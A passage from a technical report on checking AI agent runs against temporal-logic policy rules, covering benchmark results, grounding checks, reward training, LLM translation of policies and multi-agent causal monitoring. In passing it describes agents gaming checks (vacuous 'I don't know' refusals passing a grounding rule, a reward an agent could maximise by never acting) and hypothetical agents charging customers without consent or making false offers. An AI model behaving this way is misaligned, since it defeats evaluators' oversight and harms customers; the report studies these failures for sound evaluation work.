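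The researchers gave computed arguments a low weight because one early arithmetic error can spoil every later call. Order counts heavily, and a single misplaced call can break the global ordering rule and several pairwise rules at once. Violations of pairwise order alone accounted for 55% to 77% of the weight the models lost.

| Model | Compliance | Correct answers | Global order |
|---|---|---|---|
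| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 98.9% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 43.3% | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 82.8% | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 50.8% | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 94.4% | 0.15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 32.5% | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 55.6% | 0.12 |

Every model scored lowest on the global-order layer. Compliance and correctness were only loosely correlated (0.60) across the 84 combinations of model and template. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly with a compliance score of 0.74, while Qwen3-Next-80B had a compliance score of 0.87 but answered only 43% correctly.

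An agent can score high on compliance and still give wrong answers, because the rules check its tool calls and not its final answer. On one template, Gemma-4-26B had a compliance score of 0.965 but only 6.7% correct answers. That template requires the agent to add up the tool results itself, so an addition mistake would make the answer wrong without breaking any rule.

### How many of the order violations were real failures

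DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results are harder to interpret. It passed only 15% of the checks on global order, but 95% of those on call counts and 96% of those on exact arguments.

Suppose that in the template with even and odd numbers, the list is 8, 5, 2. The reference run handles the numbers in that order, and an agent might reasonably handle the even ones first:

| | Calls in order |
|---|---|
| Reference | `tool_a_list`, `tool_b(8)`, `tool_c(5)`, `tool_b(2)`, `tool_d` |
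| Agent | `tool_a_list`, `tool_b(8)`, `tool_b(2)`, `tool_c(5)`, `tool_d` |

The agent breaks the global-order rule because it never calls `tool_b` after `tool_c`. But none of the three middle calls depends on another's result, and the sum is the same in any order. It would have been a real failure if the agent had called `tool_d` before processing the last number, because the sum would have been missing a term.

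The tools in this benchmark have no side effects, unlike a tool that charges a card, so the order of calls affects the result only when one call needs the output of another. An agent that often made calls before it had the outputs they needed would usually get their arguments wrong, unless it could predict those outputs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rarely got arguments wrong, so most of its order violations probably did not affect the result. Gemma-4-26B passed 83% of the exact-argument checks and gave far more wrong answers, so a larger share of its order violations may have affected the result.

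Some violations came from batching, where an agent issues several calls in one step instead of one after another, as in the procedure. The researchers name batching as a cause but don't count how often it happened. They also describe the ordering as "step-boundary", which suggests that a call counts as earlier only if it belongs to an earlier step. Batched calls would then fail an order rule even if the agent listed them in the right sequence. However, the formal definition gives every call its own position.

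The global-order rule also fails if the agent skips any call in the reference sequence, and `Before` is false if either of its calls is missing. An agent that stopped early would therefore lose points for order as well as for call counts. Missing calls can explain only a small part of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result, since its counts were nearly always right.

An evaluator could reasonably argue that the agents had a written procedure and should have followed it exactly, since in a laboratory or a bank, departing from the prescribed order can be a fault even when the result is right. Rules that enforce a procedure should come from what the procedure requires. The rules here come from one correct run, as a reference trajectory does, so they include the order in which that run happened to take some steps as well as the order that was necessary.

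The pass rates of 0.11 to 0.69 are therefore good evidence that models depart from a reference order more often than they choose the wrong tool, but poor evidence of how often they would charge a customer before asking. The researchers could answer much of the question by rescoring the recorded runs with order rules only for pairs of calls where one uses the other's result.

When the same rules blocked violating calls during the run and warned the agent, compliance rose for five of the seven models, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share of correct answers fell from 94% to 71%.

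### Grounded answers and refusals

The researchers also used a rule to test whether agents' answers rested on what they had read. Three models answered questions about where a function or class is defined in 16 public Python projects. They could list directories and open files. The rule required every file path, function and identifier in the answer to appear in a file that the agent had opened:

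`forall e in names(answer). e in names(files_read)`

In one run, an agent listed three directories of the plotting library matplotlib, opened no files, and named a plausible but wrong file. The rule correctly rejected the answer as unsupported.

The models answered under two prompts. The default prompt told them to read the code and not rely on memory. The strict prompt told them to state only what they had read, and otherwise to say that they didn't know.

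| Model | Grounded, default prompt | Grounded, strict prompt | Refusals among grounded answers, strict prompt | Correct and grounded, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.8% | 54.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 91.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.6% | 13.1% | 71.4% | 3.4% |

The strict prompt raised grounding scores, especially for Gemma-4-31B, but most of the improvement in the two larger models came from refusals. "I don't know" contains no names, so it satisfies the rule vacuously. A refusal may be the right response when the agent has found nothing, but it should be counted separately. The evaluator could require an answer to contain at least one name to count as grounded.

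Grounding also differs from correctness. Under the default prompt, 48.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were grounded but wrong. Typically, the agent opened a file and named it as the answer, but the definition was elsewhere.

The opposite error is also possible. A correct path that the agent saw only in a directory listing counts as ungrounded. A long answer fails if even one name in it is unsupported, so an answer with 53 of 76 names supported received the same verdict as an answer with none.

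These choices help explain why the rule and the DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge that graded the same traces agreed little more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge could accept evidence from any tool result, including directory listings, and could use its own knowledge of well-known libraries.

The researchers suggest that ungrounded correct answers came from the models' memory of popular projects. In the main text, they support this by reporting that correctness fell from 52% to 24% as projects became less popular. But the appendix results show the reverse, with 52% correctness on the least popular projects and 24% on the most popular. This doesn't support the memory explanation, although popular projects are also larger and harder to search.

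### Training an agent on its score

Because the compliance score gives partial credit, it can also serve as a reward in training. An agent that follows most of a procedure receives a higher reward than one that follows none of it, even if both give wrong answers.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 short tasks from 15 simplified templates. For each task, the model made 16 attempts, and training shifted it toward the attempts with higher rewards. The reward had three parts:

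- half came from the compliance score;
- a quarter came from the correctness of the answer, with a little credit for a wrong answer in the right format;
- a quarter came from how closely the calls matched the reference run.

They then tested the model before and after training on tasks it had not seen:

| Test | Runs | Correct answers | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns with new values | 83 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.56 → 0.85 |
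| Unseen patterns | 39 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.63 → 0.80 |
| Trained patterns with unseen tool names | 39 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.56 → 0.78 |

On the two patterns the model had not trained on, correct answers rose from 3 to 18 out of 39. The model had, however, trained on other tasks with loops, branches and the same tools. The results with new tool names make it unlikely that the model had simply memorized sequences of names.

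The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the temporal rules, because the reward also included scores for correct answers and for copying the reference run, and all three parts improved together during training. Isolating the effect of the rules would require training the same model without the compliance score and comparing the results. The experiment also used only one small model, so it isn't clear whether a larger model, which would start with fewer mistakes, would benefit as much.

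An airline that used its three rules as the only reward would face a worse problem, because an agent could earn the maximum by never changing a booking, much as Bacchiani's agents learned to avoid the activating square. The rules in *AgentLTL* are less open to this because most require particular calls, so an agent that did nothing would break nearly all of them. The reward for correct answers gives further protection.

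Training also made the model worse at one pattern, a small nested loop. Correct answers fell from 6 of 7 runs to 1 of 7, and compliance fell from 0.96 to 0.56. The researchers call the untrained model's success "near-vacuous" because, they say, it made very few calls and happened to satisfy permissive rules. That explanation is hard to reconcile with rules that require the whole reference sequence and the right number of calls, and it doesn't account for the six correct answers. Training may instead have damaged an ability the model already had, though seven runs are thin evidence.

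## Where the rules come from and how they go wrong

A monitor applies a rule exactly as written, even if the rule is wrong. Take the policy sentence "obtain explicit confirmation before changing a booking". Call-centre staff would rarely find it unclear, but anyone who turns it into a formula has to decide how it applies to runs like these:

| Question | A run that forces an answer |
|---|---|
| What counts as confirmation? | The customer opens with "add a bag, I confirm", and the agent adds it without stating a price |
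| For which change? | The customer agrees to one bag, and the agent adds two |
| How often? | The customer agrees to a bag and a seat change in one message, and the agent makes two calls |
| Does a failed call use up the customer's yes? | The update tool returns an error, and the agent tries again |
| Are there exceptions? | The agent adds the bag to the wrong booking and immediately removes it |

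Existing tests differ on the first question. AgenTest treats early consent as a trap for the agent. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) includes a retail test in which early consent seems to be enough. The customer's only message asks for a new delivery address and adds, "I already confirm this address change." The test's formal model includes a condition for this confirmation that no tool call can make true, so the confirmation must come from the message.

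*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) adds a tool to τ³-bench, a later version of the benchmark. The agent uses the tool to ask for permission and receives it as structured data, which avoids the need to interpret the customer's words. The rule's author still has to decide what each permission covers.

On failed calls, the earlier rule about unused confirmations can give a bad answer. If `update` includes failed attempts, the failed call uses up the confirmation and the retry counts as a violation. The author can avoid this with a second proposition, `updated`, that is true only when the tool succeeds:

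`G(update → previous((not updated) since confirm))`

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found a similar gap in τ²-bench's retail policy, which limits some tools to one call per order without specifying whether a failed call counts.

Even after answering these questions, the author can get the form of the formula wrong. The first two formulas below are plausible mistakes, and the third is the airline's rule.

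| Formula | Plain reading | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `F update → F confirm` | A run with an update has a confirmation somewhere | satisfied | **satisfied** | satisfied | satisfied |
| `G(update → previous confirm)` | The event right before every update is a confirmation | satisfied | violated | **violated** | satisfied |
| `(not update) W confirm` | No update happens before the first confirmation | satisfied | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

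The first formula is too weak and passes T2, where the agent charges the card before asking. The second is too strict and fails T3 because the agent rereads the reservation between the customer's yes and the update.

### Experts and process owners

*AgentTrustCI* (2026), which describes automated tests for agents written in Java, gives the example of a request that allows only a direct catalogue lookup. An agent that searches the catalogue first can return the right description and still break this rule. The workflow's owner is best placed to decide whether the extra search is acceptable, and the test records that decision.

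Few people know both temporal logic and the business. Rule templates help with the notation, but someone still has to work through the policy sentence by sentence, which is slow for a long manual. That makes it tempting to have a language model do the translation.

### Translation by language models

A translation can go wrong in its logical form, as in the two faulty formulas above, or in how it links words to propositions, for example by leaving the cancellation tool out of `update`.

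*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measures these errors separately with a benchmark called VLTL-Bench. Its three robot settings are a warehouse, traffic lights, and search and rescue. A program fills 43 templates with actions and objects to produce sentences and their correct formulas. Each formula comes with one trace that satisfies it and one that violates it.

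Translation has three steps:

1. **Lifting** finds the phrases that name events and replaces them with placeholders, giving a sentence such as "at least one of prop_1, prop_2 or prop_3 holds".
2. **Translation** turns that sentence into a formula.
3. **Grounding** matches each placeholder to a condition in the setting. For instance, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" should become `search(wine_glass)`.

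The table shows the best result on each measure.

| Measure | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting: overlap with the correct phrases | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Logical form, given the correct placeholders | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding: individual propositions correct | 82.3% | 69.5% | 34.4% |
| Grounding: every proposition in a sentence correct | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
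| All steps together | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

Grounding was clearly the weakest step. A small model trained for the task got the perfect scores for logical form, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 88% to 92% with the best prompting method. The sentences came from only 43 templates, so even a perfect score is weak evidence about policies that people write freely.

The last row is hard to reconcile with the one above it. In the warehouse, 46.2% of complete translations supposedly succeeded, although at most 13.0% of sentences had all their propositions right. The last row closely matches the share of formulas that gave the right verdict on both example traces. Some formulas with wrong propositions probably passed that test, so two traces are too few to validate a rule.

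In *Are Large Language Models Fluent in Declarative Process Mining?*, Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2025) tested whether rules keep their meaning when translated into English and back. They generated 180 sets of 5 to 20 DECLARE rules and had each of ten language models describe every set in English, then translate its own description back into rules. A solver checked whether the original and final sets allowed the same runs.

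GPT-4o did best overall. Across the models, the final rules excluded some of the original runs more often than they allowed extra ones, so they were more often too strict than too loose. In grading, rules that are too strict would fail agents that had done nothing wrong.

Most models did better when the score was the share of short traces on which the two sets agreed. But sets with many random rules reject most traces, so two such sets can agree on many traces without meaning the same thing. The round trip can also hide errors, because if a model makes the same mistake about "precedence" in both directions, the original rule comes back intact.

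The models in both studies are old by current standards, and newer evidence is less direct. In their 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark were semantically correct. That benchmark uses PDDL, a language for planning problems, so its figures can't be applied to temporal rules. GPT-4.1 generated AgenTest's rules, and 88% of them were correct. MANTRA used GPT-5.4 without assuming its output was correct.

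### Discovery from recorded runs

Rules can also come from recorded behaviour. A simple method is to fill each rule template with every pair of events and keep the rules that hold in all the good runs.

T1, T3 and T4 contain seven kinds of event between them, which gives 42 possible precedence rules. Seventeen of these hold in all three runs, but the airline wants only two of them. One of the other 15 requires authentication before the agent proposes a price. *AgentLTL* has the same problem, because it takes its rules from a single correct run.

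Bad runs narrow the choice. Fionda and colleagues cite research on learning formulas that separate positive examples from negative ones. With T2 as the negative example, only two of the 17 rules distinguish it from the good runs:

- `(not update) W confirm`
- `(not update) W propose`

The second rule would let the agent propose a change and make it without waiting for an answer. To rule it out, the learner would need a run where the agent does that. The authentication rule isn't on the list because T2 follows it. Discovery is therefore a good source of candidate rules, but someone who knows the policy has to choose among them.

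### How MANTRA builds and validates its checks

MANTRA, from the group behind MENTOR, generates tests from a written manual and a list of tools. It has GPT-5.4 formalise the same passages twice, and a solver looks for disagreements between the two versions:

1. A program splits the manual into passages and selects a few. The model picks the relevant tools and writes a request with specific names and values.
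2. The model writes checks for that request. They can require or forbid a call, or require one call to come before another.
3. Separately, the model writes a "world model" of the same passages, which states what must be true before each tool call and what the call changes.
4. Z3, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together, searches for disagreements in sequences of up to 16 calls.
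5. A language model decides which version is at fault and proposes a repair. The search then runs again, for up to five rounds.

The forward search looks for a sequence that passes every check but includes a call the world model doesn't allow. Finding one suggests the checks are too weak. The backward search looks for a sequence that the world model allows but that fails exactly one check, and if it finds one, that check may be too strict. In either case, the world model could be wrong instead.

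In one example, an employee wants a monitor that is in stock. The manual requires the agent to check the inventory before assigning someone to collect the item. The first version of the checks required both calls but allowed them in any order. Z3 found a sequence that passed these checks with the assignment first, and the repair added the required order.

The new check, as printed, requires only that some inventory check comes before some assignment. A run would pass if it assigned a picker, checked the stock, and then assigned a picker again. The forward search should also find that run unless another check excludes it.

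The final benchmark includes 285 of the 703 generated tests. Most of the others still had disagreements after five rounds. Anand and colleagues also inspected the tests that passed both searches and found none where the model had made the same mistake in both the checks and the world model.

They did find faults that the solver had missed. Some checks required city names where the booking tool expected airport codes. In a game-based medical setting, one check accepted only cookies as the sugary food for a diabetic patient, although another passage of the manual, which the program had not selected, listed alternatives such as cake and yogurt. These are mostly errors in linking words to values, and comparing two logical models is poorly suited to catching them.

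### Why reviewers confirmed only 16 of 281 failures

Quan and colleagues ran MANTRA's 132 airline, retail and telecom tests five times each on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The checks reported 281 failures, but human reviewers confirmed only 16 (5.7%) as violations of a business rule.

Part of the gap comes from how the reviewers counted. MANTRA runs its tests without a simulated customer and instructs the agent to finish without asking for confirmation. The reviewers therefore did not count it as a violation when an agent stopped to ask or acted without the required confirmation. Either behavior can still fail a check, because an agent that stops to ask never makes the required call, and one that goes ahead may make a change that a check forbids without confirmation.

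The reviewers also didn't count runs in which the agent left the task unfinished without breaking a rule. In Anand and colleagues' tests of other models, 76% of failed checks involved a call that never happened, and only 2% involved calls in the wrong order. The reviewers confirmed only 7 of 28 failures even on τ²-bench's hand-written tasks.

The counting rules probably don't explain all of the unconfirmed failures, though. In MANTRA's tests, agents most often missed lookup calls, such as `get_item_details`. If the policy required a lookup before a change and the agent made the change without it, the reviewers could have confirmed a violation. Many of the unconfirmed failures may therefore come from checks that required unnecessary lookups.

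Two printed telecom tests show that the checks can be inconsistent. In both, the agent must restore a suspended phone line, but only one requires it to look up the customer's bills first. The world model behind that test doesn't require the lookup, so the backward search should have flagged the check. A language model then presumably decided to keep it.

Quan and colleagues don't break down the 265 unconfirmed failures, so readers can't tell how many came from each cause. The 5.7% is also not an estimate of how many checks are correct, because each test ran five times. If each failure is a separate run, as few as 53 tests could account for all 265. Still, the result shows that a failed MANTRA check, in this setup, is poor evidence that an agent broke a business rule.

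### Testing a specification before use

The first test is the one that would expose the airline's conflict over recording notices: whether any run can satisfy all the rules together.

*Permission Denied* (2026) applies a practical version of this test to coding agents under strict security policies. It replays each task's reference solution under the strictest policy. If the solution no longer passes, the researchers try to write one that complies. A task counts as "blocked by design" when the policy forbids something the task requires. The researchers also review runs that reached the goal but failed the grader, to check whether the grader was too strict.

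The second test runs the rules on trajectories whose correct verdicts are already known. In *AgentTrustCI*, these include bad trajectories, and the test passes only if the checker rejects them. In the airline example, T2 exposes the formula that is too weak and T3 exposes the one that is too strict, while T1 exposes neither.

The third test reorders events in a good run and checks which verdicts change. Swapping each neighbouring pair of events in T1 gives five new runs:

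| New order | Rule violated | What the airline learns |
|---|---|---|
| read before authenticate | none | This is fine, since the rules restrict only updates |
| propose before read | none | The agent can quote a price before seeing the fare class, so a rule may be missing |
| confirm before propose | none | The customer can agree before hearing the price, so a rule may be missing |
| update before confirm | rule 1 | The rule works |
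| notify before update | rule 3 | The rule works |

The third row matters only if the labeller can mark a `confirm` before any proposal. It can't if `confirm` is defined as agreement to a change the agent has just proposed. Otherwise, the airline should add the rule `(not confirm) W propose`.

None of the five swaps violates rule 2, because authentication happens long before the update, but moving authentication to the end would violate it. No reordering of T1 can violate `F update → F confirm`, because that formula doesn't constrain order.

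### The objection that formal rules hide contestable choices

A verdict of "violated" depends on how someone chose to read the policy. τ²-bench's airline policy lets the agent offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a reservation. In two tasks, the agents mostly took this to mean they couldn't compensate a customer whose reservation stayed the same. The benchmark's reference answer was more lenient, and only 1 of 24 runs passed.

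A formula could enforce the agents' reading:

`(not compensate) W (change or cancel)`

Under the lenient reading, this rule wouldn't exist. Either reading gives an exact verdict, but the verdicts differ for an agent that pays compensation without changing anything. Someone who saw only the compliance score wouldn't know that it depended on a disputed phrase.

Cao found 17 points in the airline and retail policies that allow more than one defensible reading. They affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks, and three models averaged 37% success on those tasks, compared with 51% on the rest. GPT-5, the strongest model, had the largest drop. Cao takes this as evidence that the tasks were ambiguous and not just difficult, but a model with a higher success rate also has further to fall on tasks that every model finds hard. The maintainers of τ³-bench independently revised all seven tasks, which is better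 evidence of ambiguity, although they also revised 22 others.

Defenders of formal rules can reply that the ambiguity was already in the policy. Grading with a reference answer or an LLM judge also depends on some reading of the policy, usually an unstated one. When τ³-bench's maintainers revised the tasks, they allowed a customer to upgrade a basic-economy ticket in order to change the flight in one task but not in another. Applying the same formula to both tasks would have exposed the conflict, whether the formula allowed or banned the upgrade.

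This reply works only if people who know the policy examine the rules, but many of them can't read temporal logic. Fionda and colleagues suggest translating the formal rules back into English. But they also found that translation can change a rule's meaning, so a manager might approve a sentence that doesn't match the formula. It would be safer to show the manager two short runs that the rule grades differently and ask whether both verdicts are right.

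If the policy supports both readings, the evaluator can grade every trajectory under each and report those where the verdicts differ. This adds very little time because checking a stored trajectory is fast.

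## Requirements that temporal rules do not capture

Some requirements are hard to write as temporal rules even when the policy is clear. Suppose the agent in T1 offers the bag for $50 and falsely adds that the fee is refundable. The customer agrees, the agent makes the update and sends the notice, and the run satisfies all three of the airline's rules. The customer agreed before the update, as the rules require, but agreed to a false description.

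### Meaning

Kekatos and colleagues treat policies about the meaning of free text as a separate class that a monitor of tool calls can't check. For example, a monitor can flag an agent for sending an email with harmful text, but it would flag a harmless email in the same way. Because of this limit, their rules caught few of R-Judge's unsafe records. About 29% of STAC's cases also fall in this class.

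A program can check part of an offer's accuracy by comparing the price in the offer with the price charged. The false promise of a refund needs a reader. An LLM judge or a person could label each offer as accurate or not, and a rule could then require an accurate offer before the customer agrees:

`(not confirm) W accurate_offer`

It is harder to establish whether the customer understood the offer. A customer who writes "yes" may believe that $50 covers the return flight too. A judge can assess whether the offer was clear, but the log doesn't show how the customer understood it, so someone would have to ask the customer.

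### Quality and efficiency

T3 rereads the reservation once. An agent that reread it 20 times would satisfy the same rules but keep the customer waiting. The airline could allow at most three lookups, but then a run with three would pass and a nearly identical run with four would fail, so a numeric score is more useful here than a pass/fail verdict.

*AgentLens* (2026) scores the trajectories of coding agents from 0 to 100. The score depends on how many of the expected states a run visits, roughly in what order, and whether the agent does each kind of work at the usual stage. It also penalizes backtracking and blind retries. A similar score for the airline might put T3 below T1 because of the second lookup, although no rule forbids it and rereading was sensible. The airline should therefore report efficiency separately from violations.

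Tone and helpfulness need a judge or a person. Flynt explicitly leaves style, persuasion and subjective quality out of GroundEval.

### Counts and rates

The airline's third rule accepts one notice for two updates. Suppose the airline wants as many notices as updates. LTLf can set a fixed limit on a count, but it can't compare two totals that have no upper limit, although a few lines of code can. *AgentLTL* keeps totals, such as the numbers of tool calls and tokens, in a record beside the trace, and its formulas can refer to them. The airline would still need a rule about order, because the totals would also be equal if a run sent the notice before the update.

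Limiting the number of actions in a fixed period requires timestamps and a metric logic. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule against three actions on a device within six hours. On logs they wrote themselves, MonPoly flagged the third action when all three fell within six hours and did not flag actions spaced further apart. The airline could limit changes to a booking in the same way.

### Requirements that compare runs

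An agent may charge one customer $50 for a bag and another nothing, even though both have the same membership, cabin and number of bags. Each run may satisfy every rule, and the unequal treatment shows only when someone compares the runs.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general definition of such requirements. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it specifies which collections of runs are acceptable. For example, requiring the average response time in each run to be under one second is a trace property, but requiring the average over all runs to be under one second is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

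Ordinary temporal logic refers to one run at a time. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, added quantifiers over runs and called the result HyperLTL. An overview by Finkbeiner (2025), *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, includes a formula requiring that runs with the same public input have the same output:

`forall r. forall s. (input_r ↔ input_s) → G(output_r ↔ output_s)`

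Here `r` and `s` stand for any two runs, and `↔` means that both sides are true or both are false. For the airline, the input would be the facts that determine the fee, and the output would be the charge.

Applied literally, the formula would fail T1 and T3 even though they charge the same fee, because it compares the runs position by position and the charge comes at position 4 in T1 and position 5 in T3. A simpler check would compare only the total fee in each run. People at the airline would still have to decide which customers count as similar.

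Two runs are enough to prove a violation, but no number of matching pairs proves that the agent always treats similar customers alike. A language model's output also varies from run to run, so the same customer might get a different fee on a second attempt. To find out whether some group of customers is treated worse, the airline would have to compare how often each group is charged.

A 1% limit on the share of runs in which the agent charges without permission also applies to a set of runs, not to any single run. A monitor can decide whether each run contains such a charge, but checking the limit takes statistics. An agent that fails in exactly 1% of runs has a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent test runs without a failure. To bring that chance below 5%, the airline would need 299 runs without a failure. If the limit concerns only runs with an update, runs without one, like T4,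 shouldn't count towards the total.

### Calls that run in parallel

The rules so far assume that if one event comes before another in the log, the agent knew about the first when it caused the second. This can be false even with a single agent. Suppose an agent issues `verify_identity` and `update_reservation_baggages` together, in one step. The software runs them in that order and both succeed. If the labeller joins each call to its result, as in the labelling of T1, the monitor reads:

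`authenticate, update`

This satisfies the second rule, even though the agent asked for the update before it knew whether the customer had passed the identity check. To catch this, the log needs separate entries for calls and results, with `authenticate` true at the entry for its result and `update` true at the entry for its call. The monitor then reads `update, authenticate` and reports a violation.

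Whether this matters depends on the rule's purpose. If the software would have cancelled the update after a failed check, the customer was protected, and the airline might accept the run.

### What each agent knew

With several agents, a single sequence of events can be misleading even if every timestamp is right. Suppose the airline has one agent, Desk, that talks to the customer and another, Booking, that changes reservations. They share no memory and communicate only by messages, which take time to arrive. In the run below, the last column shows how many of each agent's events the acting agent knows about at that point.

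| Log order | Agent | Event | Known events (Desk, Booking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desk | Offers one bag for $50 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | Desk | Sends the details to Booking | 2, 0 |
| 3 | Booking | Receives the details | 2, 1 |
| 4 | Desk | Customer confirms | 3, 0 |
| 5 | Desk | Sends the approval to Booking | 4, 0 |
| 6 | Booking | Updates the reservation | 2, 2 |
| 7 | Booking | Receives the approval | 4, 3 |

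The confirmation comes before the update in the log, so the run satisfies `(not update) W confirm`. But Booking acted before the approval reached it, so it would have charged the card even if the customer had refused.

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, proposes a logic for such cases. It replaces "earlier in the log" with "in the causal past". One event is in the causal past of another if a chain of local steps and delivered messages leads from the first to the second. The logic has the past operators `previous` and `since`, which look back over one agent's own events, and a new operator:

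- `@A(φ)` is true if φ is true at the latest event of agent A that is in the causal past of the current event.
- `@A.x` is the value that variable `x` had at that same event, so a condition can also check that both agents mean the same booking.

Using `once`, which can be defined from `since`, the condition on each of Booking's updates is:

`@Desk(once confirm)`

At the time of the update, Booking has information about two Desk events, the later of which is sending the details. The customer had not confirmed by then, so the condition is false. If the approval had arrived before the update, Booking would have had information about four Desk events, including the confirmation, and the condition would have been true.

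The counts in the table form a vector clock. Each agent adds one to its own count at every event and attaches its counts to every message. For each agent, the receiver keeps the larger of its existing count and the attached one, then adds one to its own count for the receipt. Bollig's monitor also attaches the truth values of the relevant formulas, so each agent can evaluate its conditions without a central log. A proof checked in Lean shows that the monitor gives the same results as the logic's definition. In an example with four agents, the monitor took less than 0.08 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message.

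A single log can also make an agent appear at fault when it isn't. In Bollig's main example, one agent tests a code change and another decides whether to merge it. The tests pass, and the second agent receives the report. A later test fails, but the report of that failure arrives only after the second agent has merged the change. A log ordered by sending time lists the failure before the merge, even though the second agent could not have known about it when it merged the change.

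The same would happen if a customer agreed and then withdrew while Booking was making the change. Booking would have acted properly given what it knew, but the airline would still have charged a customer who had said no. An evaluator should grade Booking's decision and the system's result separately. A better formula would not prevent such charges. To rule them out, Booking would have to check with Desk immediately before the update, and Desk would have to hold any later change of mind until the update was done.

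#### Mistakes in causal rules

If Booking has received nothing from Desk, every formula of the form `@Desk(...)` is false. The condition `not @Desk(declined)` is then true, so Booking could make the change just because it has received no refusal. The condition `@Desk(not declined)` is safer because it is false in this situation, and requiring a confirmation is safer still.

The position of the past operator matters too. `once @Desk(confirm)` is true if, at some earlier Booking event, the latest Desk event Booking knew of was the confirmation. In the example, Desk sends the approval in a separate step after confirming, so the latest Desk event Booking knows of is never the confirmation, and the condition would stay false even after the approval arrived. A coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra made a mistake of this kind when Bollig had it write conditions for two small workflows, three times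 each. The agent found the error through its own tests, and all six final versions worked.

The causal past can contain facts the language model never read, which is a more basic problem for grading. If Desk's next message after the confirmation said only "please hurry", the confirmation would still enter Booking's causal past. Bollig's system can still use the confirmation, because the monitor carries the information alongside the message. In one of the tests, the messages contained only a meaningless token. To judge whether the model had reason to act, the evaluator also has to check what the message said.

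Bollig designed the logic to choose an agent's next step during a run, but a grader could evaluate the same conditions afterwards if the log records the sending and receipt of every message and links the two. The twelve log fields that Kekatos and colleagues propose don't include a message identifier. *Caucus V1* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a coding workflow that already records part of what is needed, since each handoff includes a count of how many times each role has acted. Meiklejohn acknowledges that this is far from a full causal history.

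### Uncertain labels

A customer who answers the $50 offer with "I suppose so" has neither clearly agreed nor clearly refused. With ordinary labels, the labeller must still mark the agreement as true or false. Fuzzy temporal logic lets the labeller assign a value between 0 and 1 instead, and uses that value to compute the verdict.

Donadello, Felli and colleagues (2025), in *LTL-based conformance checking of fuzzy event logs*, define a fuzzy version of LTLf. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. `F` takes the highest value from the current position onwards, and `G` the lowest. If the labeller gives the customer's reply 0.6, the first rule works out as follows on T1, starting from the last event:

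| | 0 authenticate | 1 read | 2 propose | 3 confirm | 4 update | 5 notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `not update` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `confirm` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| `(not update) W confirm` | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

T1 scores 0.6. T2 scores 0 however clear the later agreement is, and T4 scores 1 because it has no update.

These values measure how true something is, and Donadello and colleagues distinguish them from probabilities. If ten bookings each have a confirmation worth 0.9, joining the ten rules with "and" gives 0.9. If each confirmation instead had an independent 0.9 probability of being real, the chance that all ten were real would be only 35%. An evaluator who puts a model's confidence into the fuzzy formula would therefore get a number that could be mistaken for a probability.

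Only the labels are fuzzy in this logic. The order remains exact, so it can't express "soon" or "almost always".

Subjective LTL, which Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026) present in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, separates weak evidence from conflicting evidence. Each label has a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, which add up to 1. With the usual setting, belief is the number of observations in favour divided by the total number plus two:

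| Observations | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 0 against | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 30 for, 18 against | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

A fuzzy value of 0.6 would hide this difference. The first reply needs more readers, while the second is probably ambiguous. Thirty readings by the same model would be weaker evidence than thirty independent readings, because they are likely to share mistakes.

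The temporal operators then combine the evidence from successive steps, using a method the user chooses. Herd and colleagues generated an 80-step series of opinions about whether a vehicle was safe, with one brief drop in confidence. The rule "always safe" passed under two methods and failed under a third. Tolerating a brief sensor error may be sensible for a vehicle, but with payments the same tolerance could let many confirmed charges outweigh one that nobody approved.

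Both logics lose some advantages of an ordinary temporal rule. Someone has to choose a passing score, and a small change to it can reverse the verdict. A score of 0.6 also doesn't show a reviewer which event caused it. In the fuzzy version, some ordinary logical laws fail. "The customer confirmed or did not confirm" has a value of 0.6 in this example, so a program that simplifies formulas by treating such statements as true could change the score.

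When only a few labels are doubtful, a simpler method is to run the ordinary rule twice, once with the label true and once with it false. T2 violates the first rule either way. T1 passes only if "I suppose so" counts as agreement, so the grader can send that one sentence to a person.

### Dividing the work among graders

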